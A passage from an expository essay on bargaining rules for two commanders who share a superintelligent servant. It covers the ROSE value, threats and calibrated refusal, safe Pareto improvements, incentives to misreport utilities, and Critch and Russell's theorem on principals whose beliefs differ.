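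A commenter replied using *updateless decision theory*, in which an agent follows the policy it would have chosen before learning anything about its situation. In a game of Chicken, such an agent can choose the policy of always driving straight. If that makes opponents swerve, the agent benefits, so being truly willing to carry out the threat isn't absurd. But the opponent can reason the same way, and two such drivers crash.

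### Milder fallback points

Diffractor first proposed changing the fallback by requiring each side's plan for failed talks to be its best reply to the other's, so that neither side would regret its plan. Game theorists call such a pair of plans a *Nash equilibrium*. Diffractor prefers a *correlated equilibrium*, in which the two sides can also follow a shared random signal, as drivers follow a traffic light, provided neither gains by ignoring it. Correlated equilibria are much easier to compute, and any mixture of two of them is also a correlated equilibrium.

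For A and B, this works well when harming the other also lowers the attacker's own utility. In the earlier example, an order that lowered the other's utility by 1 lowered the attacker's by 0.1. Neither gains by giving that order if talks fail, so the fallback is (0, 0) and the Nash solution gives A 67% of the effort, as it would if there were no weapons.

It works less well if A cares only about galaxies and loses nothing by hurting B. A then does equally well by harming B or leaving B alone, so the fallback could be anything from (0, 0) to (0, −1), and A's share anything from 67% to 89%. Diffractor saw no principled way to choose among several equilibria. Having three or more players adds another problem, because what a group could earn by itself depends on whether the others cooperate or fight among themselves.

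The commenter added that such a fallback gives the players a new reason to change their own preferences before they bargain. If A came to enjoy B's suffering even slightly, harming B would become A's best reply. The commenter also suggested using whatever actually happens when talks break down as the fallback. That is usually hard to find out, since nobody observes the conflicts that people avoid, but commanders can find out more easily because they can read the default rule.

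### The ROSE value for two players

Diffractor's later proposal is the *ROSE value*, short for Random-Order Surplus Extraction. It applies to people who can pay each other and averages the outcomes of two imaginary games. In each game, one player commits to a move first, and the other then chooses the best move for themselves.

In the hot-dog example from the previous section, the two sellers can earn at most $680 together, with Seller 1 at the beach ($600) and Seller 2 at the airport ($80).

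If Seller 1 commits first, Seller 1 goes to the beach. Seller 2 would earn $100 by going there too, so Seller 1 pays Seller 2 $20 to take the airport instead. Seller 1 ends up with $580 and Seller 2 with $100.

If Seller 2 commits first, Seller 2 goes to the beach. Seller 1 could earn $300 there or $240 at the airport, so Seller 2 pays $60 to send Seller 1 to the airport and is left with $140. Seller 1 can then propose a swap, which raises the total to $680. Seller 1 guarantees Seller 2 the same $140 and keeps $540.

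The averages are $560 for Seller 1 and $120 for Seller 2. In general, let a player's *extractable surplus* be the most that player can keep by committing first and paying the other just enough to go along. Each player's ROSE value is then

½ × (largest possible total + own extractable surplus − other's extractable surplus)

For Seller 1, this is ½ × (680 + 580 − 140) = 560.

A disagreement about fairness can lead to the same numbers. Suppose each seller thinks the fair outcome is the one in which they commit first, and refuses to let the other get more than they would in that outcome. Seller 1 then limits Seller 2 to $100, and Seller 2 limits Seller 1 to $540. This wastes $40 of the possible $680. Splitting that $40 equally gives Seller 1 $560 and Seller 2 $120.

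When Seller 1 commits first under ROSE, Seller 2 does much worse than under the coco value, which gives $240. Seller 1 pays Seller 2 only the $20 that moving to the airport costs Seller 2. Under the coco value, the payment also reflects how much the move helps Seller 1. ROSE looks harsh on Seller 2 here, because Seller 2 would have gone to the beach anyway and was not bluffing.

### What ROSE resists and what it doesn't

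Suppose Seller 1 acquires the weapon that does $1,000 of damage to Seller 2 at no cost to Seller 1. Seller 1 gains $500 from this under the coco value but nothing under ROSE. If Seller 1 commits to firing, the most Seller 2 can earn alone falls by $1,000, but so does the total available, so the surplus Seller 1 can extract stays the same.

Diffractor proved that, for any number of players, ROSE values stay the same even if everyone gets buttons that can destroy any finite amount of each other's utility without reducing their own. The proof covers only unconditional harm, meaning the victim loses the same amount whatever they do.

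A seller can still gain from a conditional threat. Suppose Seller 1 sets the weapon to fire only if Seller 2 comes to the beach. Seller 2's best reply is then to go to the airport, so Seller 1 doesn't have to pay the $20. Seller 1 gets $600 when it commits first, which raises its average from $560 to $570. If Seller 2 acquires a similar weapon, the values become $540 and $140.

These are small changes for $1,000 weapons, and making the weapons more harmful would not enlarge them. A player who commits first can never extract more than the most that player could earn without being paid, which is $600 for Seller 1 and $200 for Seller 2. The reward for a threat is therefore proportional to what the threatener could gain from the victim's obedience, however much the victim would suffer. Diffractor later reported finding another rule that provably avoids the problem with conditional threats, but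 had not finished working it out.

A reader of the proposal objected that ROSE rewards honest trade too little. In the reader's example, Bob has baked some bread and can either give it to Alice or throw it away. Since he gains nothing by throwing it away, under ROSE Alice pays him one cent. If he asks her before he bakes, she also has to cover his ingredients, but he still makes almost no profit. Under the coco value, he would get half of what the bread is worth to her.

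Bob earns more if we treat handing over the bread as something both parties must agree on, rather than something he does alone. When a sale needs both signatures, ROSE splits the gain equally, so a widget worth $5 to its owner and $13 to a buyer sells for $9. A superintelligence that acts only on joint orders puts its commanders in the same position as that owner and buyer.

For three or more players, ROSE averages over every order in which they might commit. Diffractor's first attempt at a rule for three or more players grouped them into teams. It failed in a case where one player is a bomb in a shared house that will explode unless someone gives it a dollar. Nearly every team is worse off with the bomb as a member, so the rule gives the bomb less than it could get by exploding. Averaging over orders gives every player at least what they could guarantee alone.

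### ROSE points when nobody can pay

A's and B's utilities have no common unit, so ROSE needs an exchange rate between them. At any point on the Pareto frontier, the slope shows how much utility B gives up for each small unit that A gains. Diffractor uses that slope as the exchange rate and imagines that the commanders can transfer utility to each other at that rate. The starting point is a *ROSE point* if it matches the ROSE value of this imaginary game.

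On a graph, this means drawing the tangent to the frontier at a point and extending it until A gets the most A could demand at one end and B gets the most B could demand at the other. A ROSE point is halfway between the two ends of its tangent.

With a disagreement point of (0, 0), each commander could demand at most 1. The halfway condition is

1 − b = (1 − a) / 2b

where a and b are the commanders' utilities and 1/2b is the steepness of the frontier. Since a = 1 − b², this gives b = 2/3 and a = 5/9. The ROSE point is (0.556, 0.667), so A gets 56% of the effort. The tangent there runs from (0.111, 1) to (1, 0.333), and the ROSE point is its midpoint.

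A ROSE point is never worse for anyone than a fair lottery over who commands the servant. The tangent lies on or above every feasible outcome, so at the end where A has everything, B has at least 0, which is what B would get if A actually won. At the other end, B has 1. At the ROSE point, halfway between the ends, B therefore has at least 0.5, as does A by the same reasoning. In the running example, both do better than the lottery's expected result, the random-dictator point of (0.5, 0.5).

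Now suppose A can threaten B with a harm of 1. The disagreement point moves to (−0.1, −1), but the most each commander could demand is still 1. The tangent and its midpoint don't move, whereas the Nash solution shifts sharply towards A.

| If talks fail | Disagreement point | Nash | ROSE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Idle, at no extra cost to either | (0, 0) | (0.667, 0.577) | (0.556, 0.667) |
| Idle, with an epidemic in B's territory | (0, −0.5) | (0.811, 0.434) | (0.556, 0.667) |
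| The servant harms B on A's orders | (−0.1, −1) | (0.872, 0.358) | (0.556, 0.667) |
| Everyone dies | (0, −5) | (0.991, 0.097) | (0.556, 0.667) |
| Protect everyone, otherwise idle | (0, 0.5) | (0.411, 0.768) | (0.400, 0.774) |
| Last orders: half to A, half idle | (0.5, 0) | (0.833, 0.408) | (0.778, 0.471) |

Under ROSE, the disagreement point serves only to limit what the other side can demand. If B can fall back on 0.5, A can't demand more than 0.75, because beyond that B would rather let the talks fail. A fallback that is worse for B than A's total victory doesn't limit A's demands, however much worse it is. Two negotiators who discover that sharks will eat them if the talks fail should therefore keep the terms they had, unless one of them was relying on the old fallback to limit the other's demands.

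Commanders who can't walk away therefore can't limit each other's demands, but a terrible fallback doesn't reduce what they get from the bargain either. Of the rules considered so far, ROSE is the most favourable to someone in B's position, who has the most to fear if bargaining fails. The default rule still matters when it would leave a commander with something worth keeping. If the last orders favoured A, A still gets 78% of the effort.

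Under ROSE, commanders no longer gain by being dangerous, but they do gain by wanting more, because the rule depends heavily on the best each side could hope for. If A has no use for more than two-thirds of the effort, the most A can demand falls from 1 to 0.667, and A's share falls from 56% to 35%. Kalai-Smorodinsky would have given A 48%.

There can also be several ROSE points. When Alice and Bob shared a cake, the frontier ran from (30, 0) through (20, 20) to (0, 30). The even cut is a ROSE point, and so are (15, 22.5) and (22.5, 15), where one of them has a one-in-four chance of getting the whole cake and they otherwise cut it evenly. Alice and Bob would still have to choose among the three, perhaps with Diffractor's ratchet. At least one ROSE point always exists with two commanders. Diffractor hoped to prove that one exists for games in general but had not done so.

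### Refusing with a calibrated probability

A bargaining rule removes the reward for threats only if both sides accept the rule, so someone who faces an unfair demand still needs a policy for answering it.

Suppose you and another person have 100 units to divide. You think 50 each is fair, but they demand 60. Always accepting would encourage such demands, while always refusing would leave you both with nothing whenever you honestly disagree about fairness. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky suggested accepting with a probability just below 5/6. The other person then expects slightly less than 60 × 5/6 = 50, so they would do better by asking for 50, and you still expect about 33. If they demand 90, you accept with a probability just below 5/9.

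This applies directly to A and B. Suppose both accept (0, 0) as the disagreement point, but A insists on the Nash solution and B thinks the ROSE point is fair. A's utility would be 0.667 under Nash and 0.556 under ROSE, which is again 5/6 as much. If B accepts A's terms slightly less than five times out of six, A gains nothing by insisting. But both commanders then lose about a sixth of what they could have had because of a sincere disagreement about bargaining theory.

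The rule needs an adjustment when refusal hurts the person making the demand. In one version of Chicken, a driver gets 5 if the opponent swerves, −100 from a crash, and an average of 2 if a fair coin decides who swerves. If the other driver has vowed not to swerve, you can swerve 97% of the time and that driver will still average less than the coin toss would give.

B loses much more under this policy when A threatens real harm. Suppose A demands the 0.872 it could get under the Nash solution by threatening B, and the servant will carry out the threat if B refuses. To hold A below 0.556, B can accept at most 67% of the time, and it suffers the harm the other 33%. B's expected utility is then about −0.09, whereas giving in would have given it 0.358. The policy is good only if A learns of it in time and drops the threat.

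The rule also has a loophole when the other side can make a second offer. They could demand 90 out of 100 and, if you refuse, offer an even split. You would accept the first demand slightly less than five times in nine and the second offer always, so they would average about 72 instead of 50. You could refuse to consider any second offer, or the commanders could have the servant close the talks after one refusal, but either way neither side could reopen the talks after learning something new.

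### Making failure less harmful

Another approach leaves threats and demands as they are but makes failure to agree less destructive. A *safe Pareto improvement* is a change to how the parties bargain that leaves none of them worse off, whatever they were going to do. Oesterheld and Conitzer introduced the idea in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing*, which considers people who send representatives to negotiate without knowing how those representatives will behave.

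DiGiovanni, in *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* (2026), gives two main examples of safe Pareto improvements. Two sides could agree to simulate a war if their talks fail and abide by the result, much as some armies once settled battles by single combat. Or one side could adopt a *surrogate goal*. For example, B might decide to care slightly more about something pointless, such as keeping a certain rock from being painted blue, than about the harm A can threaten. If B would give in just as readily to threats against the rock, A does slightly better to threaten the rock. If A then carries out the threat, it only paints the rock blue.

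Neither example removes the reward for threats. Both are designed to preserve each side's bargaining power, so A gets about as much by threatening the rock as by threatening B's citizens. That makes such changes easier for A to accept.

But people may refuse an improvement because they fear it will encourage the other side to demand more. In *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games*, DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé (2024) studied when each side would choose such an improvement for its own benefit. The players in their model submit computer programs that can read each other's code before acting.

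In one example, two AI assistants schedule a meeting for two people. Slot 1 is worth 3 to the first person and 1 to the second, slot 2 is the reverse, and slot 3 is worth 1 to each. If the assistants choose different slots, there is no meeting and both people get 0. Each assistant may insist on its own person's favourite because it expects the other to give way.

DiGiovanni and colleagues add a second stage. If the programs' original demands clash, each program produces a set of outcomes it would accept instead. If the sets overlap, the players get one of the best outcomes in the overlap, and if they don't, the players are left with their original, clashing demands.

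Under the main theorem's assumptions, every player is willing to use a program that guarantees each side at least its worst payoff among all the efficient outcomes, which for the meeting is 1 each. *Individually incentivized safe Pareto improvements in open-source bargaining*, an informal account of the result, explains that this floor gives your opponent no more than conceding everything to you would, so offering it in place of war gives them no new reason to hold out. An offer above the floor might give them one, and with some beliefs a player would refuse to make such an offer, so the theorem can't guarantee more.

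For A and B the floor is (0, 0), because each commander's worst efficient outcome is the other's total victory. The theorem would guarantee that no threats are carried out and that not everyone dies, but it wouldn't guarantee either commander any of the servant's effort.

The assumptions are also demanding. The players must commit without seeing each other's choices, their commitments must be fully credible, and they must be confident that nobody will punish them for offering a fallback. DiGiovanni has since noted that the second-stage program offers the floor even to opponents who have become more aggressive, which leaves it open to exploitation. Making the offer conditional would probably fix this, but DiGiovanni had not yet confirmed the details.

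The *Research* page of the Center on Long-Term Risk, where DiGiovanni works, lists three reasons an agent might still opt out: the other side might demand more, taking part might make the agent look less aggressive, and the parties might insist on different improvements.

Commanders of a single servant can get the same floor far more easily. They only need a default rule that never leaves either of them worse off than if the other had won outright, and the servant can enforce that rule without the commanders reading each other's code.

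### Would refusal policies last?

Calibrated refusal deters A only if A sees B's policy before settling on a threat. DiGiovanni, in *A high-level model of AI bargaining* (2026), describes a contest over this timing. Before bargaining starts, each side can bind itself to part or all of a strategy, prepare better ways of binding itself, or open and close the channels through which it learns about the other's commitments. Bargaining begins once each side knows the other's full strategy. The two sides then either make compatible demands or fall back on what they had planned in case their demands were incompatible.

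The model allows the two strategies to be incompatible. In *Taboo “equilibrium”* (2026), DiGiovanni asks why two very capable agents might lock in incompatible demands, and goes through three ways Bob might try to avoid this.

Bob could look at Alice's strategy before choosing his own. But Alice can foresee this and commit to demanding more from anyone who looks first, since they probably plan to adapt to her strategy. Bob may therefore prefer to commit without looking and risk a fight.

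Bob could instead choose his strategy without seeing Alice's, but include a clause that lowers his demands if they conflict with hers. Alice then has a reason to demand more from any strategy that contains such a clause.

Finally, Bob could hope that Alice reasons as he does, so that if he chooses a fair demand, he can be confident that she will too. DiGiovanni thinks this needs much more than a shared decision theory, because Alice and Bob might still model the situation differently or notice different evidence about each other.

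Calibrated refusal seems to face the same difficulty. B wants a policy that A's threats won't change, so that A has no reason to make them, but A has the same reason to want a policy of threatening that B's refusals won't change. If both commit before seeing what the other has done, B refuses a third of the time, as in the example above, and each time the servant carries out the harm.

DiGiovanni gives two reasons to doubt that superintelligent agents would predict each other well enough to avoid conflict. Past behaviour in smaller, safer disputes may be a poor guide to a unique contest with enormous stakes, and both sides have a reason to stay ignorant until they have committed. These arguments don't show that conflict is likely, and DiGiovanni doesn't claim that it is inevitable, but they are a good reason not to rely on refusal alone.

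The model describes two agents that can each make binding commitments, which A and B can do only if the servant lets them. If the servant accepts no irrevocable orders from either commander alone, A can still announce that it will never back down, but B has much less reason to believe the announcement. The commanders would also be unable to bind themselves to refusing threats, but that is a small loss if nobody can make a binding threat.

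### Threats, offers and refusals to help

A servant that ignores orders given by only one commander achieves most of what these bargaining rules attempt, without having to recognise threats. ROSE can't replace this protection, because if the servant would harm B on A's orders, A can expect 0.872 from ordinary bargaining and has no reason to accept 0.556 under ROSE.

ROSE is more useful as part of the founding agreement, for threats that the servant can't block. Suppose the founders expect to bargain under the Nash solution and fear that both will buy weapons. In the previous section's example, the resulting arms race left them with payoffs of (0.551, 0.397). If the servant will apply ROSE, weapons of that kind are a waste of money, and the founders get (0.556, 0.667). A does slightly better than after the arms race, but would prefer a Nash bargain without weapons to either outcome.

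The founders might also tell the servant to forbid threats, but someone would have to define a threat. One definition compares outcomes with a baseline. An offer would make you better off than the baseline if you accept, a threat would make you worse off than the baseline if you refuse, and a refusal to help leaves you at the baseline. For commanders, the natural baseline is the default rule, which determines what the servant does when they don't agree. Suppose A withholds consent while an epidemic spreads through B's territory. If the default is idleness, A is only refusing to help. If the default is to protect everyone, the servant ends the epidemic without A's consent, and A could make B worse off only by stopping the cure.

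A threat can also be defined by its motive, as a plan to do something that you wouldn't otherwise want to do, in order to change someone's behaviour. A bank that repossesses the houses of people who stop paying isn't threatening them in this sense, because it wants its money back whether or not the warning works. The servant could test an order by asking whether A would still want it carried out if B could never find out. A would not give up 0.1 to hurt B in secret, so that order fails. An order to fill a galaxy with art that B finds revolting passes if A would want it done even without B knowing.

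The two definitions give different results for the epidemic. If A withholds consent only to get a better deal, it is making a threat by the second definition, even though the default is idleness. But if the servant overruled every such refusal, A could not bargain, because withholding consent is its only power.

The motive test would also forbid some threats that most people want to allow, such as a householder's warning that she will fight burglars, when she might rather lose her gold than fight once they are inside. And a commander could pass the test by changing what it wants. If A's movement taught its members to enjoy B's misery, the servant would find that they sincerely wanted it.

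The baseline definition is easier to apply and harder to manipulate, but it leaves the moral question to whoever writes the default rule. If the founders make idleness the default, A may use the lives of B's citizens as leverage. If they make protection for everyone the default, A may not, but its share of the effort falls to about 40% under either Nash or ROSE.

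## What if commanders misstate their wishes or disagree about the facts?

The calculations so far used the commanders' true utilities and assumed that the commanders agreed about the facts. The servant has to learn those utilities, and the simplest way is to ask. A commander who knows which formula the servant will apply can then tailor the answer to get a better result.

### What a commander gains by lying

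Suppose the servant does nothing until the commanders reach a deal. If both commanders are honest, the Nash solution gives A 67% of the servant's effort and leaves B with a utility of 0.577. B could do better in several ways.

B can pretend to be less risk averse than it is by reporting that its utility is nearly proportional to its share of the effort. The two commanders then look almost identical, so both the Nash and the Kalai-Smorodinsky solutions split the effort about equally. B's true utility from half the effort is 0.707.

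B shouldn't exaggerate its tolerance for risk too much. If B claims to enjoy risk, the servant will conclude that both commanders would be happy with a coin toss for everything, which is worth only 0.5 to B. But A could gain by claiming to enjoy risk. If the servant believed that A's utility was x to the power 1.5, where x is A's share, the Nash solution would give A 75%.

*Misrepresentation of Utilities in Bargaining* (Kıbrıs, 2002) reviews the case where everyone knows how each side ranks the outcomes and only their attitudes to risk are private. Under the Nash solution, each side does best to report as little risk aversion as it can, whatever the other side reports. Economists usually exclude claims to enjoy risk, so the lowest report allowed is risk neutrality. When the sides are dividing a single good, the result is an equal split. The extra sixth of the effort that A gets from the Nash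 formula therefore depends on B reporting its attitude to risk honestly.

When there are several goods to divide, people can also lie about which ones they want. Sobel's *Distortion of Utilities and the Bargaining Problem* (1981) studies two people who each report whatever utility function serves them best. In some equilibria, they end up with what they would have had if they had split everything equally and then traded at market prices. Kıbrıs extended the result to larger groups and to shared projects, but warns that lying can also produce wasteful agreements.

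A commander can also gain by lying about how tolerable it would find a failure to agree. In Critch's example, a player exaggerates her fallback so that the other will concede more control of the machine. If B says that an idle servant is worth 0.5 to it when the true value is 0, A's share falls to 41%.

B gains most by hiding its willingness to compromise. Suppose B claims that 99% of the effort would satisfy it completely, but that anything less would be a disaster, a hundred times as bad as getting 99% would be good. The servant then finds hardly any agreement B would accept, so the Nash solution gives A 1%.

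| What B reports | A's share under Nash | B's true utility |
|---|---|---|
| The truth | 67% | 0.577 |
| Almost no risk aversion | about 50% | about 0.71 |
| Idleness is worth 0.5 | 41% | 0.768 |
| Less than 99% would be a disaster | 1% | 0.995 |

Kalai-Smorodinsky protects A hardly any better against the last lie, giving it 1.3%.

### Armstrong's proof that liars prosper

A better bargaining rule can't completely remove the incentive to lie. In *In the Pareto world liars prosper*, Armstrong proved that someone can sometimes gain by lying under any rule that always picks an efficient outcome and treats the two sides alike when their positions are identical.

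The proof compares two situations in which Alice and Bob choose among five plans, or lotteries over them. Each cell gives Alice's utility, then Bob's.

| Plan | Truth in the first situation | Truth in the second situation | What the rule hears in both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0, 1) | (0, 1) | (0, 1) |
| 2 | (0.95, 0.95) | (0.6, 0.4) | (0.95, 0.4) |
| 3 | (0.6, 0.6) | (0.4, 0.6) | (0.6, 0.6) |
| 4 | (0.55, 0.55) | (0.55, 0.55) | (0.55, 0.55) |
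| 5 | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |

In the first situation, honest reports would lead to plan 2, which gives Alice and Bob 0.95 each, but Bob claims that plan 2 is worth only 0.4 to him. In the second situation, honest reports would lead to plan 4, which gives each 0.55, but Alice exaggerates what plans 2 and 3 are worth to her. The lies make the two situations look the same, so the rule must choose the same outcome in both.

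Given the reports, every efficient outcome mixes either plans 1 and 2 or plans 2 and 5, so one of the two lies works whichever outcome the rule picks. If the rule gives plan 1 any chance, Bob's lie benefits him in the first situation, because he really gets a mixture of 1 and 0.95. If the rule picks plan 2, or a mixture of plans 2 and 5, Alice's lie benefits her in the second situation, because she really gets at least 0.6 instead of 0.55.

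*Even with default points, systems remain exploitable* (Armstrong, 2013) shows that fixing the disagreement point from outside, so that nobody's report can move it, doesn't prevent this. The lies in the proof concern only the five plans, so they work just as well when the disagreement point is fixed.

The proof shows only that lying helps the liar in some situations. Armstrong also found that under the Nash, Kalai-Smorodinsky and Mutual Worth solutions, a liar can obtain whichever outcome it likes best among those the rule could accept, by reporting very low utilities for all the others. B's claim that it needs 99% is a lie of this kind. An honest bargainer facing such a liar ends up barely better off than with no deal, and may think the deal was fair.

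*Lying in negotiations*, Armstrong's follow-up, extends this to every rule that depends only on the utilities and the disagreement point. If such a rule would choose an outcome for an honest Alice and some possible partner, Bob can get that outcome by pretending to be that partner.

These stronger results assume that the liar knows the other side's utilities, that the other side is honest, and that the rule is applied to the liar's reported utilities as if they were true. Armstrong was unsure how much a liar could gain if both sides hid their wishes.

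If both sides tell the most extreme lies, they usually get the default. When A and B each insist that less than 99% would be a disaster, the servant finds no acceptable division and idles. The default rule therefore also determines how much the two sides lose when both lie.

### Honesty by lottery

A fair lottery over who commands the superintelligence rewards honesty. A commander who lies about their favourite outcome can't improve their chance of winning, and gets a worse result if they win.

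Armstrong's proof doesn't apply to the lottery because the lottery doesn't always pick an efficient outcome. As shown earlier, A and B would both prefer a 60–40 split to the lottery.

Rules under which nobody can gain by lying tend to be wasteful. *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Critch and colleagues, 2020) applies a theorem that the philosopher Allan Gibbard proved in 1978. The theorem implies that any such rule must be a lottery over two kinds of simpler rule. One kind considers only two possible outcomes, and the other lets a single person choose from a fixed menu.

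In *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025) studied a common way of training AI systems, in which people compare possible behaviours and training favours the ones they prefer. They found that when a rule leaves no reward for lying, the average benefit to k people can be as low as 1/k of the best possible, or half for two commanders.

The lottery can do this badly. Suppose A and B each value total victory at 1 and a joint project at 0.99. The project gives them 1.98 in total, but the lottery gives them only 1, because it doesn't take second choices into account.

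Kleine Buening and colleagues also showed that allowing lies can be worse, because under an existing training method one person can make the result almost arbitrarily bad for the group by exaggerating a preference about something nobody cares about. They proposed a method based on the median of what people want, which nearly removes the incentive to lie if the system can choose from a very flexible range of behaviours. But the method approaches the best result only as the number of people grows, so it is of little use to two commanders.

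The lottery may be more useful as a default rule. Suppose A and B bargain under the Nash solution, and the servant holds the lottery if they fail to agree. Both can still lie about compromises, but neither can push the other below 0.5, because either can refuse and take the lottery. A's share stays between 50% and 75%, whereas a good liar could take almost everything if the servant stayed idle when they failed to agree. If both lie too much, they get the lottery, which leaves A about 0.13 and B about 0.11 worse off than an honest Nash bargain would.

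### AI lawyers

Kosoy's bargaining proposal for many users faces the same problem, because users have a reason to misrepresent their utilities. Kosoy suggested giving each user a virtual "AI lawyer" that decides what to tell the bargaining system on the user's behalf. Users would have no reason to lie to their own lawyers, and skilled negotiators would have no advantage. Kosoy accepted that the lawyers might still not reach the ideal bargain.

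Wei Dai objected that the lawyers would have the same incentives as their clients. In Kosoy's proposal, everyone dies if there is no agreement, so a lawyer could claim that an outcome its client would tolerate is worse than death. That would rule out the outcome and might leave one the client prefers. The lawyer would keep exaggerating until the gain from a slightly bigger lie no longer justified the extra risk of no agreement. Each lawyer ignores the risk to the other lawyers' clients, so the chance that everyone dies can't be zero.

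Wei Dai added that lawyers would lie more if failed talks were less terrible. Suppose B's lawyer can tell the truth and get B 0.577, or exaggerate and get two-thirds of the effort, worth 0.816 to B, at some risk that the talks fail. If failure means everyone's death, which B rates at −5, the lawyer should accept a risk of up to 4%. The limit rises to 29% if the servant would idle instead, and to 76% if it would hold the lottery.

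A milder default therefore makes failure more common but less harmful. That is worth accepting if the lawyers might misjudge each other, because a mistake that leads to a lottery is survivable.

Lawyers do remove one source of unfairness, since neither commander loses just for being a worse liar. But A and B would still need a way to check what the lawyers report.

### Learning wishes from behaviour

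The servant could ignore what commanders say and watch what they do. Researchers already train AI systems to infer a person's goals from their actions, but most of these methods assume that the person isn't trying to mislead the system.

Fickinger and colleagues studied a robot that watches several people act and then tries to maximise the sum of their utilities. A person can shift the robot's compromise in their favour by acting as if they like something more than they do. For one common learning method, the researchers found a fast algorithm that computes the most advantageous way to act, so computational difficulty does not prevent this manipulation.

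Someone who lies through actions has to live with the direct results, though. To pretend to love apples, for example, they have to eat a lot of apples. Suppose each person rates outcomes in whole numbers from 0 to M. The direct result of a misleading act then rates at least 1 point lower than that of an honest act, while the robot's response can improve things by at most M points. If people care more than M times as much about the direct results of their own acts as about what the robot does, lying never makes them better off.

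Even if a vote's direct consequences are too small to remove every incentive to lie, they can remove some. For a vote among three people on three options, Fickinger and colleagues calculated that a voter could gain by lying under a third of the possible preferences when the vote had no direct consequences. This fell to a ninth when the direct consequences mattered as much as the result.

What a superintelligence might do for commanders A and B matters far more than anything they could do for themselves, so once they know it is watching, they have a strong incentive to act in ways that misrepresent their preferences. A government could ban insurance and gamble with its budget for a few years if that would persuade the superintelligence that it didn't mind risk.

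Commanders' behaviour from before anyone expected such a superintelligence is better evidence of their preferences, because they had no reason to fake it. If B spent decades buying insurance and storing grain, it is probably risk averse. Kosoy suggested using past data but wondered whether it would contain enough information. The superintelligence could learn a lot about B's attitude to famine from its grain stores, but very little about how many galaxies B would accept in exchange for half its territory.

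### A servant that can read its commanders

The results on lying assume that the rule has to accept what people report. A superintelligence might do much better by comparing a commander's claims with everything they had ever written, or by watching their face as they made the claims. Armstrong's possible remedies include inspecting the other side's code and history, and refusing to trade with anyone whose wishes are hard to discover. Kosoy suggested using lie detectors, or uploading people's minds and letting the AI system inspect the copies.

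A servant like this would easily see through B's claim that it needs 99% of the effort. Smaller lies might go undetected if B's leaders had never worked out how much risk they would accept, because the servant would then have no definite fact to find.

As with the motive test for threats, commanders could change their wishes instead of lying about them, for instance by choosing leaders who sincerely believe that any compromise is a disgrace. Kosoy similarly questioned whether a lie detector could catch people who had deceived themselves. The founders could have the servant measure everyone's wishes as of some date before the bargaining rule was known, but if a commander is a state, they would still have to decide whose wishes count.

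The commanders might not agree to being read. With an idle default and the Nash solution, B gets 0.577 if the commanders are read accurately and about 0.71 with the lie about risk, so accurate reading would leave B worse off and A better off. To get B's consent, A might have to offer something in return, such as a default rule that B prefers.

Reading only one side would be worse than reading neither, because it would give the other side the knowledge that Armstrong's liar needs. The same is true if the servant reads both commanders and tells one of them what it found. The servant should therefore keep what it learns to itself and use it only to calculate the bargain.

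### A bet about a cake

Even honest commanders may disagree about how the world works. Critch and Russell studied principals with different beliefs about what their shared agent will observe.

In their example, Alice and Bob own a robot that will soon divide a cake. As before, each gets 30 from a whole cake, 20 from half and 0 from none. Neither cares what colour the cake is, but Alice is 90% sure it will be red and Bob is 90% sure it will be green.

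Sharing the cake equally gives Alice and Bob 20 each, and the whole cake is worth 30 to either of them. Suppose they instead tell the robot to give Alice the whole cake if it is red and Bob the whole cake if it is green. Alice is 90% sure it is red, so she expects 0.9 × 30 = 27. Bob is 90% sure it is green, so he also expects 27. They both prefer this bet to sharing.

A robot with fixed priorities would not carry out the bet. Suppose it looks at the cake and then maximises r times Alice's utility plus (1 − r) times Bob's, for some fixed r. Giving Alice the whole cake scores 30r, sharing it scores 20, and giving it all to Bob scores 30(1 − r). The robot therefore gives Bob everything if r is below 1/3, shares the cake if r is between 1/3 and 2/3, and gives Alice everything if r is above 2/3.

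If r is exactly 1/3, sharing the cake and giving it all to Bob score the same, so the robot could let the colour decide between them, but Alice still gets no more than 20. If r is exactly 2/3, Bob likewise gets no more than 20. So whatever r is, at least one of them expects 20 or less and would have preferred the bet.

The bet looks much worse to anyone else. Under it, one person always gets the whole cake, for a total value of 30, while sharing produces 40. Alice and Bob each expect 27 only because at least one of them is badly wrong about the cake's colour. If the robot could tell them the colour before they signed anything, they would have nothing to bet on and would probably share. But neither would want to ask, because each expects to win.

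### Critch and Russell's theorem

Critch and Russell proved that every efficient policy settles bets in this way. For A and B, a policy is efficient if and only if there are starting weights such that, at every step, the servant chooses the action that maximises

(A's starting weight) × (probability that A's beliefs gave to what the servant has seen) × (A's expected utility) + (the same three terms for B)

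The servant calculates each commander's expected utility using that commander's own beliefs, updated on what the servant has seen. Over time, it also gives more weight to whichever commander better predicted what it saw.

This is because an efficient policy maximises some weighted sum of the commanders' initial expected utilities. Alice's expected utility is 0.9 times her utility if the cake is red plus 0.1 times her utility if it is green. For Bob, the probabilities are reversed. A decision about red cakes therefore counts nine times as much towards Alice's expected utility as towards Bob's. If they start with equal weights and the cake is red, Alice's share of the weight becomes 90%, which is above 2/3, so she gets the whole cake.

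If both were only 60% sure, the winner would get 60% of the weight and the robot would share the cake. Both would prefer this, since a bet for the whole cake would be worth only 18 to each of them.

If the commanders have the same beliefs, the probabilities are always equal, so the weights never change. The theorem then reduces to an older result by Harsanyi, in which the agent maximises a fixed weighted sum. The earlier method, in which the servant turns a bargain into a single goal with fixed weights, therefore works only for commanders who agree about the facts.

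### The loser's wish to bargain again

Suppose A thinks a distant planet is 90% likely to have oceans and B thinks it is 30% likely, though neither cares whether it does. They choose the starting weights that would give the ordinary Nash division if they agreed about all the facts.

If the servant finds oceans, B's weight relative to A's falls to a third of what it was. A then gets 96% of the servant's effort, and B's utility is 0.19. If it finds none, B gets all of the effort. Before anyone looks, A expects a utility of 0.87 and B expects 0.76, compared with 0.667 and 0.577 without the bet.

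If the servant finds oceans, B will regret the deal. If B can then cancel it and bargain again from an idle default, the Nash solution restores B's utility to 0.577. A would do the same if there were no oceans. Both commanders can foresee this, so neither gains from the bet unless the loser cannot reopen the bargain. Critch and Russell note that such contracts help only if the principals keep to them after the bets are settled.

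The founders can have an obedient servant enforce the bet by making the original policy, including its shifts in weight, the servant's default rule. The loser's disagreement utility in any later talks is then whatever the bet left them with, which for B is 0.19.

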